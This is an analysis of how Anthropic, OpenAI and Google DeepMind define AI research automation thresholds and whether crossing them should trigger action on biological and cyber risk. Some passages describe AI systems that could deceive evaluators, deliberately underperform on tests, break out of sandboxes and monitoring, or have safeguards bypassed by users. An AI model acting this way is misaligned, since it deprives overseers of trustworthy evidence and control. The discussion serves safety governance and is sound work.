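# What crossing an AI research automation threshold should trigger for other risk domains

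## What counts as crossing an AI research automation threshold

An AI research automation threshold is the level of AI contribution to AI research at which a developer's safety policy calls for extra precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined at least one. If AI speeds up AI development, models that can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may arrive sooner than developers assumed when they planned the tests and protections for those dangers. How the developer should respond depends on which threshold it has crossed, because the three companies measure different things.

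### Safety frameworks and the dangers they track

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by an independent group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with one. Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards required for each, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance. It also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks.

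OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links its biology threshold to specific safeguards. The rule starts from a path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In this case, a person with basic technical training gets help making a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches the threshold, called High, if it can give such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Staff test for this with capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do before accounting for safeguards. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft and have defences against misuse in place before release. A second level, Critical, requires safeguards even during development.

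The OpenAI document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each divide severe harm into risk domains and assess each domain separately. The domains differ between frameworks.

| Risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Yes | Yes |
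| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under research only | Yes, together with biological and chemical |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes, labelled exploratory |
| Misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) | Yes | Under research only | Yes, merged with AI research |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes, as "AI Self-improvement" | Yes |

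"Under research only" refers to what OpenAI calls Research Categories, which are capabilities it studies but has not yet set High and Critical levels for. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards.

The most consequential gap is in Anthropic's column, because its current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack. Anthropic may still discuss hacking in its Risk Reports, the periodic public assessments of its models, since the table only sets the minimum they must cover. But unlike OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, Anthropic's sets no level of hacking ability at which stronger safeguards begin. Anyone asking what Anthropic should do about cyber risk once AI speeds up its research therefore has no cyber threshold to start from.

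OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, which sorts risks differently, into cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. When it came out in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework, which contains its research automation thresholds, "remains the foundation" of its approach.

### Anthropic's threshold and the 81-fold example

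Anthropic's threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Examples include AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and their ability in that field is easier to assess.

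Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's models can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is if they could take over all the work of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within five times the cost of the human staff.

The other way is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several conditions:

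- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate of progress without significant AI contributions. The doubling must hold against the rate it would expect in that case and also against the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations.
- Much of the speed-up could plausibly come from AI taking over research or engineering work, rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
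- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The words "expect" and "plausible" make the threshold easier to meet than it first looks. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a year of doubled progress, because it only has to expect one, and its November 2026 declaration that it had met the threshold rested on expectation. It also doesn't have to prove that AI was the cause, since a plausible link is enough.

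Anthropic's definition of doubling is demanding. It requires achieving in one year what would take two at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", equivalent to having 9 times the computing power with unchanged algorithms. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year. Because the gains multiply, an 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate (the logarithm of 18 divided by the logarithm of 9). The 9-fold figure is an illustration, not Anthropic's estimate of its own progress.

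Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive is a different matter, because twice the input need not bring twice the progress. Anthropic doesn't elaborate, but the example can be extended. More productive researchers improve algorithms faster, but at least in the short run they don't make chips and data centres arrive sooner. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, and we generously assume that doubling researchers' productivity also doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, the total gain is 3 × 9, or 27-fold. That is 1.5 times the old rate. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in the year, three times their old rate.

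Algorithmic progress probably rises more slowly than research productivity, because researchers need computing power to run experiments and tend to find the easy improvements first. If it rose only with the square root of research productivity (an assumption chosen for simplicity, not a measured relationship), doubling productivity would raise the overall rate of progress by about a fifth, and doubling the overall rate would take nine times the productivity. A survey in which engineers report that AI has doubled their output is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic has met its threshold.

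The July revision also clarified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if good ideas are running out, progress might have fallen to half its old speed without AI but held steady with it. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic decided not to count this because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. This makes sense for the other risk domains too: if the overall pace has not changed, dangerous biological or cyber capabilities should arrive roughly on the old schedule. However, the rule leaves out a company that already depends heavily on AI to do its research and whose pace could jump once a bottleneck eases.

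Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again in April and July. In its notes on the July version, Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", a loop in which AI improves AI, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

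### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI sets the first of its two levels, High, much lower. A model reaches it when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. At this level, the company still employs all its researchers, and they still choose what to work on. OpenAI describes the level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

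A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate.

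OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress in one fifth of the time, or at five times the speed, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the speed. The two are hard to compare exactly because a model generation has no fixed size. But on Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a ninefold gain per year, a fivefold rate sustained for a year would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵), while Anthropic's threshold requires 81-fold (9²). OpenAI's framework has no level between High and Critical, although they are separated by a very wide range of acceleration.

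### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a capability level at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, contains two CCLs for machine learning research and development (section 3.2.2).

*Acceleration level 1* applies to a model that the company has used to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates." *Automation level 1* applies to a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The same risk domain includes a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade oversight rather than how much research it does.

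Google DeepMind's automation level closely resembles Anthropic's replacement route but has a stricter cost condition. It requires "approximately comparable" costs, whereas Anthropic's route requires costs within a factor of five, so an AI workforce at four times the human cost would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

The acceleration level is the vaguest of these definitions. It specifies no multiple, baseline year or minimum duration. The company could count a 30 per cent rise as substantial, or it could require a doubling. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, welcomes most of the changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The objection is especially strong here because the company judges both its own speed and what "substantially" means.

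It is reasonable to rely on the company's own records for this. Tests for biological weapons risk have to be conservative, because a determined attacker might get more out of a model than the developer's testers did. But Google DeepMind does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does itself, so it reserves the option of using evidence about its own progress, alongside formal evaluations, to judge whether it is near a research CCL.

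### Whether these versions are still in force

The latest known version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4. The newest version on Google DeepMind's own list is 3.1, and no later one is known.

OpenAI's document is the oldest of the three and is under revision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to better fit future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already in progress. As far as is known, OpenAI has not published the result and still uses version 2. In September it judged Astra against the Critical cyber threshold as worded in version 2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with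 new models on 17 November, still uses the three categories and the High and Critical levels. The definitions above are therefore still in use, but OpenAI's could change at short notice.

### A model's ability and a company's pace

Anthropic's replacement route, OpenAI's superhuman research agent and Google DeepMind's automation level describe what a model can do. Anthropic's doubled rate, OpenAI's one-fifth rule and Google DeepMind's acceleration level describe how fast a company, or the whole field, is moving. OpenAI's High level mixes the two, since its definition refers to a model's impact on the company's researchers, but in practice OpenAI assigns it model by model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day in November 2026 and rated Astra High for self-improvement and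 Sol below High. A measure of OpenAI's overall pace could not have given the two models different ratings.

Staff can test a model's ability before they put it to work. Measuring how much AI has sped up research takes longer, because someone has to choose a measure of progress and a baseline, collect months of results, and separate the effect of AI from that of money, staff and chips. By the time the figures are clear, the faster research has already produced new models. Anthropic reduces this problem by counting expected as well as observed acceleration, and OpenAI addresses it by pairing its lagging indicator with a leading one. Google DeepMind's acceleration level covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate development, though the company also sets separate alert thresholds a little before each CCL.

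Pace is also hard to attribute to any one model. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into research workflows, "rather than the model alone". Two companies could run identical models and progress at different speeds because one had more computing power for experiments or had reorganised its research around AI agents. Someone who stole the weights would gain the model's abilities but would not automatically progress as fast as the developer.

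This affects how much can be learned from a crossing about other dangers. If a company meets a pace threshold, its next models will probably arrive sooner and be more capable, including in biology and hacking, but the company has learned nothing new about what its current model can do in either field.

### A company moving at 2.5 times its old rate

Suppose AI has sped up a company's AI progress to 2.5 times its old rate. Human researchers still set the direction, and the company's models cannot yet replace them all. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, the company's yearly gain has risen from 9-fold to 243-fold. If its computing power still grows 3-fold a year, its algorithms are improving 81-fold a year, four times as fast as before.

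| Threshold | What it measures | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replaces all research staff | Model's ability | No |
| Anthropic: doubled rate of progress | Pace | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely |
| OpenAI High: engineer assistant for every researcher | Mixture | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI Critical: superhuman research agent | Model's ability | No |
| OpenAI Critical: a generation in one fifth of the 2024 time | Pace | No |
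| Google DeepMind acceleration level 1 | Pace | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| Google DeepMind automation level 1 | Model's ability | No |

"Almost certainly" is an inference, because OpenAI's High level is not defined strictly by pace. Giving every researcher an extra engineer would at most double the number of people at work, and making algorithms improve four times as fast would take more than that. The Critical level is still some way off, since a model generation that took twenty weeks in 2024 now takes eight and the threshold is four weeks.

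So at this one speed, the company has crossed Anthropic's only research automation threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two, and the lower of Google DeepMind's two. A headline that it had "crossed the AI research threshold" would be true under all three frameworks but mean something different in each.

The answers also depend on details that the figure of 2.5 leaves out. If the company sped up by buying far more computing power, with AI contributing little, it has crossed none of the pace thresholds, because all three companies require AI to be at least part of the cause. AI might instead have caused a single jump to 2.5 times the old rate, after which the rate held steady. Google DeepMind's acceleration level would still apply, but Anthropic could argue that its own did not, because nothing pointed to further acceleration.

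The result also depends on the baseline, which is fixed at 2024 for OpenAI and is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much for Anthropic. If the hypothetical company had already doubled its 2024 speed by spending more, a further factor of 2.5 from AI would bring it to five times the 2024 pace, which is OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the model had caused the fivefold improvement or only added to the gain from spending, and version 2 of its framework has no rule for dividing the credit.

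Finally, suppose the company has just trained a model that can do everything its research staff do, at the same cost, but has not started using it. The company's research has not sped up, yet the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold by the replacement route and reached Google DeepMind's automation level. If the model is better than the best human researchers, it has also reached OpenAI's Critical level.

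## Why crossing it might require action on biological, cyber and other risks

The companies link automated AI research to other dangers in the documents that define their thresholds. Anthropic writes that automating AI research could speed up AI so much that the other threats on its list "develop very quickly". OpenAI warns that new risks could emerge so fast that "our current oversight practices are insufficient" to find and reduce them. Google DeepMind calls the ability to do AI research a possible "cross-cutting risk factor", because it could lead to severe harm through misuse, misaligned AI or wider disruption of society.

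None of the companies spells out why a crossing should change what it does about biology or hacking. The argument needs five premises:

1. When a company crosses a research automation threshold, the general capabilities of its models are improving faster than before.
2. Some of that improvement reaches biology and hacking.
3. The company planned its tests and safeguards for a slower pace.
4. The crossing comes early enough for the company to act on it.
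5. Acting early costs less than acting late.

If all five are true, a developer that crosses the threshold should act on biological and cyber risk without waiting for its tests in those domains to show a problem. Such a rule is a cross-domain requirement, meaning that crossing a threshold in one risk domain obliges the developer to act in another.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is true by definition for thresholds that measure pace, such as Anthropic's doubled rate of progress. It is less certain for thresholds that measure a model's ability, because the company may not be using the model yet, and even if it is, a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit progress. Still, the company has strong commercial reasons to use such a model at once, so the premise would probably become true soon after the crossing. OpenAI's High level supports the premise least,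 because giving every researcher a good assistant might increase the overall pace only modestly.

The best evidence on whether general progress extends to biology and hacking comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which introduced a programme for using the model to defend important software, describes the model's strength in cybersecurity as "a direct result of that broader capability". A model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its security flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found it more capable than earlier models and watched it carry out multi-stage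 attacks on vulnerable test networks.

In biology the same model changed much less. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons background to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But in an earlier trial, ten people using the even older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, perhaps because they had four days instead of three. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the biological risk picture was similar to before.

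General AI progress can improve a model's biological capabilities, even if it spreads unevenly. Sceptics can fairly say that much of the difficulty in making a biological weapon lies in laboratory skill, which faster AI research does not directly supply. But Anthropic reported that its Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. They beat specialised protein models at this without being explicitly trained for it. Partly because of such results, Anthropic was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough.

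Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in 2024, partly because it thought the ability to automate AI research might be an early sign of the ability to automate research in other fields. A model that can design machine learning experiments, interpret the results and try again may be able to do the same when planning laboratory work in biology. If so, crossing the threshold would matter for biology even if AI progress did not speed up.

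The third premise, that companies planned for a slower pace, is best supported by evidence from hacking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A safeguards team that relied on the eight-month figure in its late 2025 plans would have been badly behind within half a year.

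However, companies mostly test when they have a new model, so if models arrive twice as often, the tests do too. OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release, and Google DeepMind may test more often if fast progress erodes its safety buffer. This works well for automated tests, which a company can run in hours or days, but poorly for trials that need people. Because expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model) and human trials took longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, then relied on automated tests to check that the snapshot was comparable to the final model. Running the same tests more often also would not have helped where Mythos Preview reached their ceiling, as it did on many of the tests that Anthropic could score objectively, so the company had to rely more on judgment.

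The premise about timing is the weakest. Trends in model performance are one of Anthropic's main ways of looking for acceleration, and it describes them as "highly noisy and backward-looking". METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage, and that its staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. For hacking, the signal was late. When Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability in April 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold.

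Even if crossing the threshold comes late for hacking, it could still give early warning in biology, where the most serious capabilities may not have arrived. Companies can also set earlier triggers. OpenAI uses its High threshold partly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research and security that it will need at Critical. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for lighter measures, but version 3.4 of its policy contains none. Until it adds them, its research threshold is a doubtful early warning for other risks.

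Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the precaution. Suppose a precaution costs the company C if taken now. Without it, there is a probability p that a dangerous capability arrives before the company is ready and causes damage L. The precaution is worth taking when C is less than p × L. Crossing the threshold raises p but does not lower C or L. A modest rise in p can therefore justify inexpensive steps, such as designing new tests or hiring people to build safeguards, but it would take a far larger rise to justify halting development.

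Early action also burdens other people. When Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public in June, it blocked the model from answering most questions about biology and chemistry, including those from legitimate researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards were "overly broad". The same restrictions on a model with no demonstrated skill in biology would hinder researchers just as much and protect very little. However, a company can loosen a filter in a week, but it cannot take back stolen weights or undo an attack. It is clearly better to prepare early than to wait, but much less clear that companies should restrict users early.

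### Stolen weights, insiders and unreliable evidence

Everything so far concerns the developer's own next models, for which faster testing is a sensible response. Research automation could also lead to biological or cyber harm in three ways that faster testing would not prevent.

One is theft. Someone who steals the weights of a model that is good at AI research can use it to develop a more dangerous one, even though the stolen model might pass every biology test. Google DeepMind makes this argument and bases its security recommendations on it. The recommendations use a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels mean protection against more capable attackers. Google DeepMind recommends a little more than level 2 for models that reach its biological or cyber CCLs, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate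 it. The thief would still need a great deal of computing power and would lack the developer's surrounding research systems. That limits the plausible thieves mainly to states and well-funded organisations, which are also the hardest to keep out. The right response is stronger protection of the weights, which has to be in place before a theft happens.

Insiders could misuse a model without stealing it. Developers often use their most capable models internally before release, and with fewer restrictions. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into wide internal use six weeks before it announced the model. Faster research may widen the gap between these internal models and those the public can use. Anthropic recommends that, once AI research is automated, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help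 in causing a catastrophe. It wants the controls to cover the chief executive too. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. Google DeepMind is less concerned about insider misuse in biology and hacking, and considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now.

Anthropic has already had a gap of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company did not run its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations with its models. This does not prove that anyone misused the models, but the gap lasted eleven months at a company that had filters and wanted them on, and testing the models more often would not have revealed it. Guarding against the insider route requires filters on internal use, logs of who asked for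 what, limits on who can modify a model, and regular checks that all of these are working.

Third, crossing the threshold could undermine the evidence that companies use to decide whether a model is safe. Once AI does most of the research, it may also write the safety tests, run them and analyse the results. Anthropic warns that such systems might be capable of deception, and that developers should then consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect. A misaligned model could hide its successor's skill in virology, for example. More tests of the same kind would only produce more suspect evidence, so people, or AI systems with no connection to the model, need to repeat the most important experiments and inspect the raw results. For a model that may deliberately underperform, OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that defeats the behaviour or assuming the highest level of ability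 that the results allow. Suspect evidence is a particular problem for an affirmative safety case, in which the developer must argue that its system is acceptably safe.

### Why each domain's own threshold might be enough

The opposing view is that companies need no cross-domain requirement because each domain already has its own tests and threshold. If faster research produces a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the biology tests will detect that ability and the biological safeguards will apply. If the tests don't detect it, there is no added biological risk to guard against yet. The tests work the same way whether the model took two years or two months to develop.

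There is a strong case for basing each domain's safeguards on tests in that domain. A biology test gives direct evidence about biology, while crossing the AI research automation threshold gives indirect evidence about future models. Safeguards are also specific to particular skills. A filter that blocks requests for attack code does nothing about virology, so it is hard to know which safeguards to raise until someone knows which skill has become dangerous. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both match safeguards to a particular capability at a particular level. Extra work in every domain also takes people away from the domain that most needs them. Anthropic had a similar problem with its first policy, which required a full reassessment after at most three months of improvements to a trained model. It lengthened the period to six months in 2024 because teams were spending their time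 on frequent testing instead of on more thorough tests and better methods.

But the view assumes that every serious danger has a threshold, and Anthropic has none for hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called it "odd, even now" that the company left cyber risks out of the core threats in its August report. He understood the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought that in practice Anthropic had to deal with it. The omission is harder to defend because Anthropic's own proposals for legislation list offensive cyber operations as one of four risk categories that the law should require developers to test for and mitigate.

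The domains are also less separate than the view requires. OpenAI points out that a model skilled at hacking and able to work for long periods without direction could break through the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI might then lose its ability to track every other risk, including the biological ones. In this case, a result in one domain is a good reason to check the safeguards in another, whatever the tests there have found.

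Another weakness is that tests can detect a danger only once the model exists. If the safeguards then take longer to build than the company is willing to wait, it must either release the model without them or accept the delay. Anthropic faced that choice with Mythos Preview.

### How Anthropic handled Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, largely because of the model's cyber capabilities. It gave access to companies such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post for Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the components of an exploit and then chain those into a complete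 attack.

Anthropic said at the time that it wanted to release models of this class eventually, but first had to make progress on "cybersecurity (and other) safeguards", according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) cited the same condition when the public release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement.

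The public model, Claude Fable 5, has filters that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, only to approved users.

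Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government imposed export controls three days after the release, because Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with an additional filter, but maintains that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, since much weaker models could find the same flaws. If that is right, the safeguards were adequate from the start, but Anthropic had not given the government enough reason to believe so.

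The episode largely supports the domain-by-domain view. Anthropic found a danger in one domain, held back the model, built safeguards and then released it. A cross-domain requirement would have added nothing in April, because Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its research threshold. But managers chose to hold the model back after seeing the test results, and Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A company under more commercial pressure could have seen the same results and released the model without breaking any rule in Anthropic's policy.

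Much of the work on the safeguards also came late. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Mythos Preview had been in wide internal use since 24 February. If Anthropic had moved those people in March, it might have shortened the delay or had more time to narrow the filters. The nine-week delay was tolerable when no competitor had forced a decision and only customers were waiting, but it would take up a much larger share of the time between models if AI had doubled the pace of progress.

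An alarm based on the general pace of progress could have given Anthropic a reason to start sooner, but its research threshold depends on what caused the progress. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, but did not count them towards the threshold because it attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. That exclusion makes sense for detecting AI that improves AI, but a sudden jump in biology or hacking capability is just as dangerous if it comes from more computing power. A company that wants early warning in those domains should start preparing whenever its models' overall capabilities rise above trend, and treat crossing a research automation threshold as one reason to expect that they will.

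## What each company's framework says must follow

None of the three companies has promised to retest its models for biological or cyber dangers when it crosses a research automation threshold. They attach other consequences to the crossing, which vary widely in how firmly they bind the company. A few are promises, and others are goals that the company may miss as long as it reports the failure. The strictest are mostly recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone.

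### Anthropic's own plan

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Its own plan for automated AI research has five parts:

- It will complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting itself against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work. AI systems will search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or by AI, and training that departs from the constitution, Anthropic's public account of how its models should behave.
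- It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and use red-teaming to test its own auditing methods.
- It will improve its internal red-teaming until its staff are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.
- It will publish Risk Reports on the progress and findings of this work, with outside review.

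Anthropic introduces the list with "We will", but says in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The policy has detailed rules for Risk Reports but none for the security projects, the logging or the red-teaming target. Those three appear to come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate plan that Anthropic publishes and updates. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it failed to reach it. The policy does not require Anthropic to meet these goals within a set time after crossing the threshold.

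Some of the goals would help with other dangers. A team that gets better at finding jailbreaks helps prevent misuse in both biology and hacking, and the logs might expose an insider who strips the safeguards from a model. But the plan adds no biological or cyber tests and does not tighten any filter. Anthropic's biological safeguards depend on its two weapons thresholds. For known weapons, it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 package, which includes classifiers, access controls and protection of the weights. Once models can replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, it will extend that protection to more kinds of use. Both commitments depend on what a model can do in biology, so faster research alone does not change them.

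Under an older version of the policy, faster progress would have automatically triggered more frequent reassessments. From October 2024, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold gain in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of improvements to a trained model. A fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months at the illustrative rate of ninefold per year, and less than four months at double that rate of progress.

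Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework contains no such trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, however fast research is progressing, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These extra analyses would probably become more frequent if progress sped up. However, an internal model that had improved only in biology would not require one, which is a problem if the concern is that insiders will get dangerous capabilities first.

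### Outside review of redacted reports

The firmest consequence of crossing Anthropic's threshold is a procedural requirement for outside review. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold, which Anthropic calls "highly capable", and the public version is significantly redacted, Anthropic must have at least one outside party review the report. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions. That judgment belongs to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of outside trustees who help choose the board).

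The outside review requirement does not apply if Anthropic publishes nearly everything, although the trust can still ask for a review. In its summary of the company plan, Anthropic promises outside review without mentioning this condition. Anthropic says the summary adds nothing to the detailed rules, so the narrower requirement in those rules is the one to rely on.

Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. Anthropic may withhold from them only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims and their opinion of the redactions. They can publish anything except confidential details, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct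 during the review.

The outside reviewers cannot stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the reviewers might not see the report until those two have approved it. Still, outside review is the only commitment triggered by the crossing that clearly extends to biology, because the reviewers together must see every section of the report. They would see an assessment of hacking only if Anthropic had chosen to write one.

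GovAI says the Roadmap and Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. The review rule reduces that problem in the most serious case, when AI has sped up research and the public can't see the evidence.

### What Anthropic recommends to the whole industry

Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is much more demanding than its own plan. Anthropic recommends that developers that have crossed the threshold make a strong argument that using their products or stealing their weights will not make any user or team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must cover teams backed by the most capable states. It must also show that malicious insiders would get no significant help and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

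This requirement in effect applies across domains, because Anthropic does not limit the argument to particular weapons. It covers biology, hacking and anything else that could cause a catastrophe. Crossing the research threshold also raises the standard in biology without any new finding about biology. For a model that can help novices make known weapons, Anthropic recommends an argument about individuals and relatively small teams. Once the same developer crosses the research threshold, the argument must also cover states, which Anthropic expects to require security at about RAND level 4.

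Anthropic used to see the danger more narrowly. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the threat from highly automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and generally did not require anyone to steal the model weights. The current recommendation covers sabotage, theft and insiders.

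But it is only a recommendation. In version 2.2 of the policy, also from May 2025, Anthropic repeated its original commitment not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. It abandoned that approach in February 2026 because the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

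Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own opinion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. GovAI thought being honest about such limits was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

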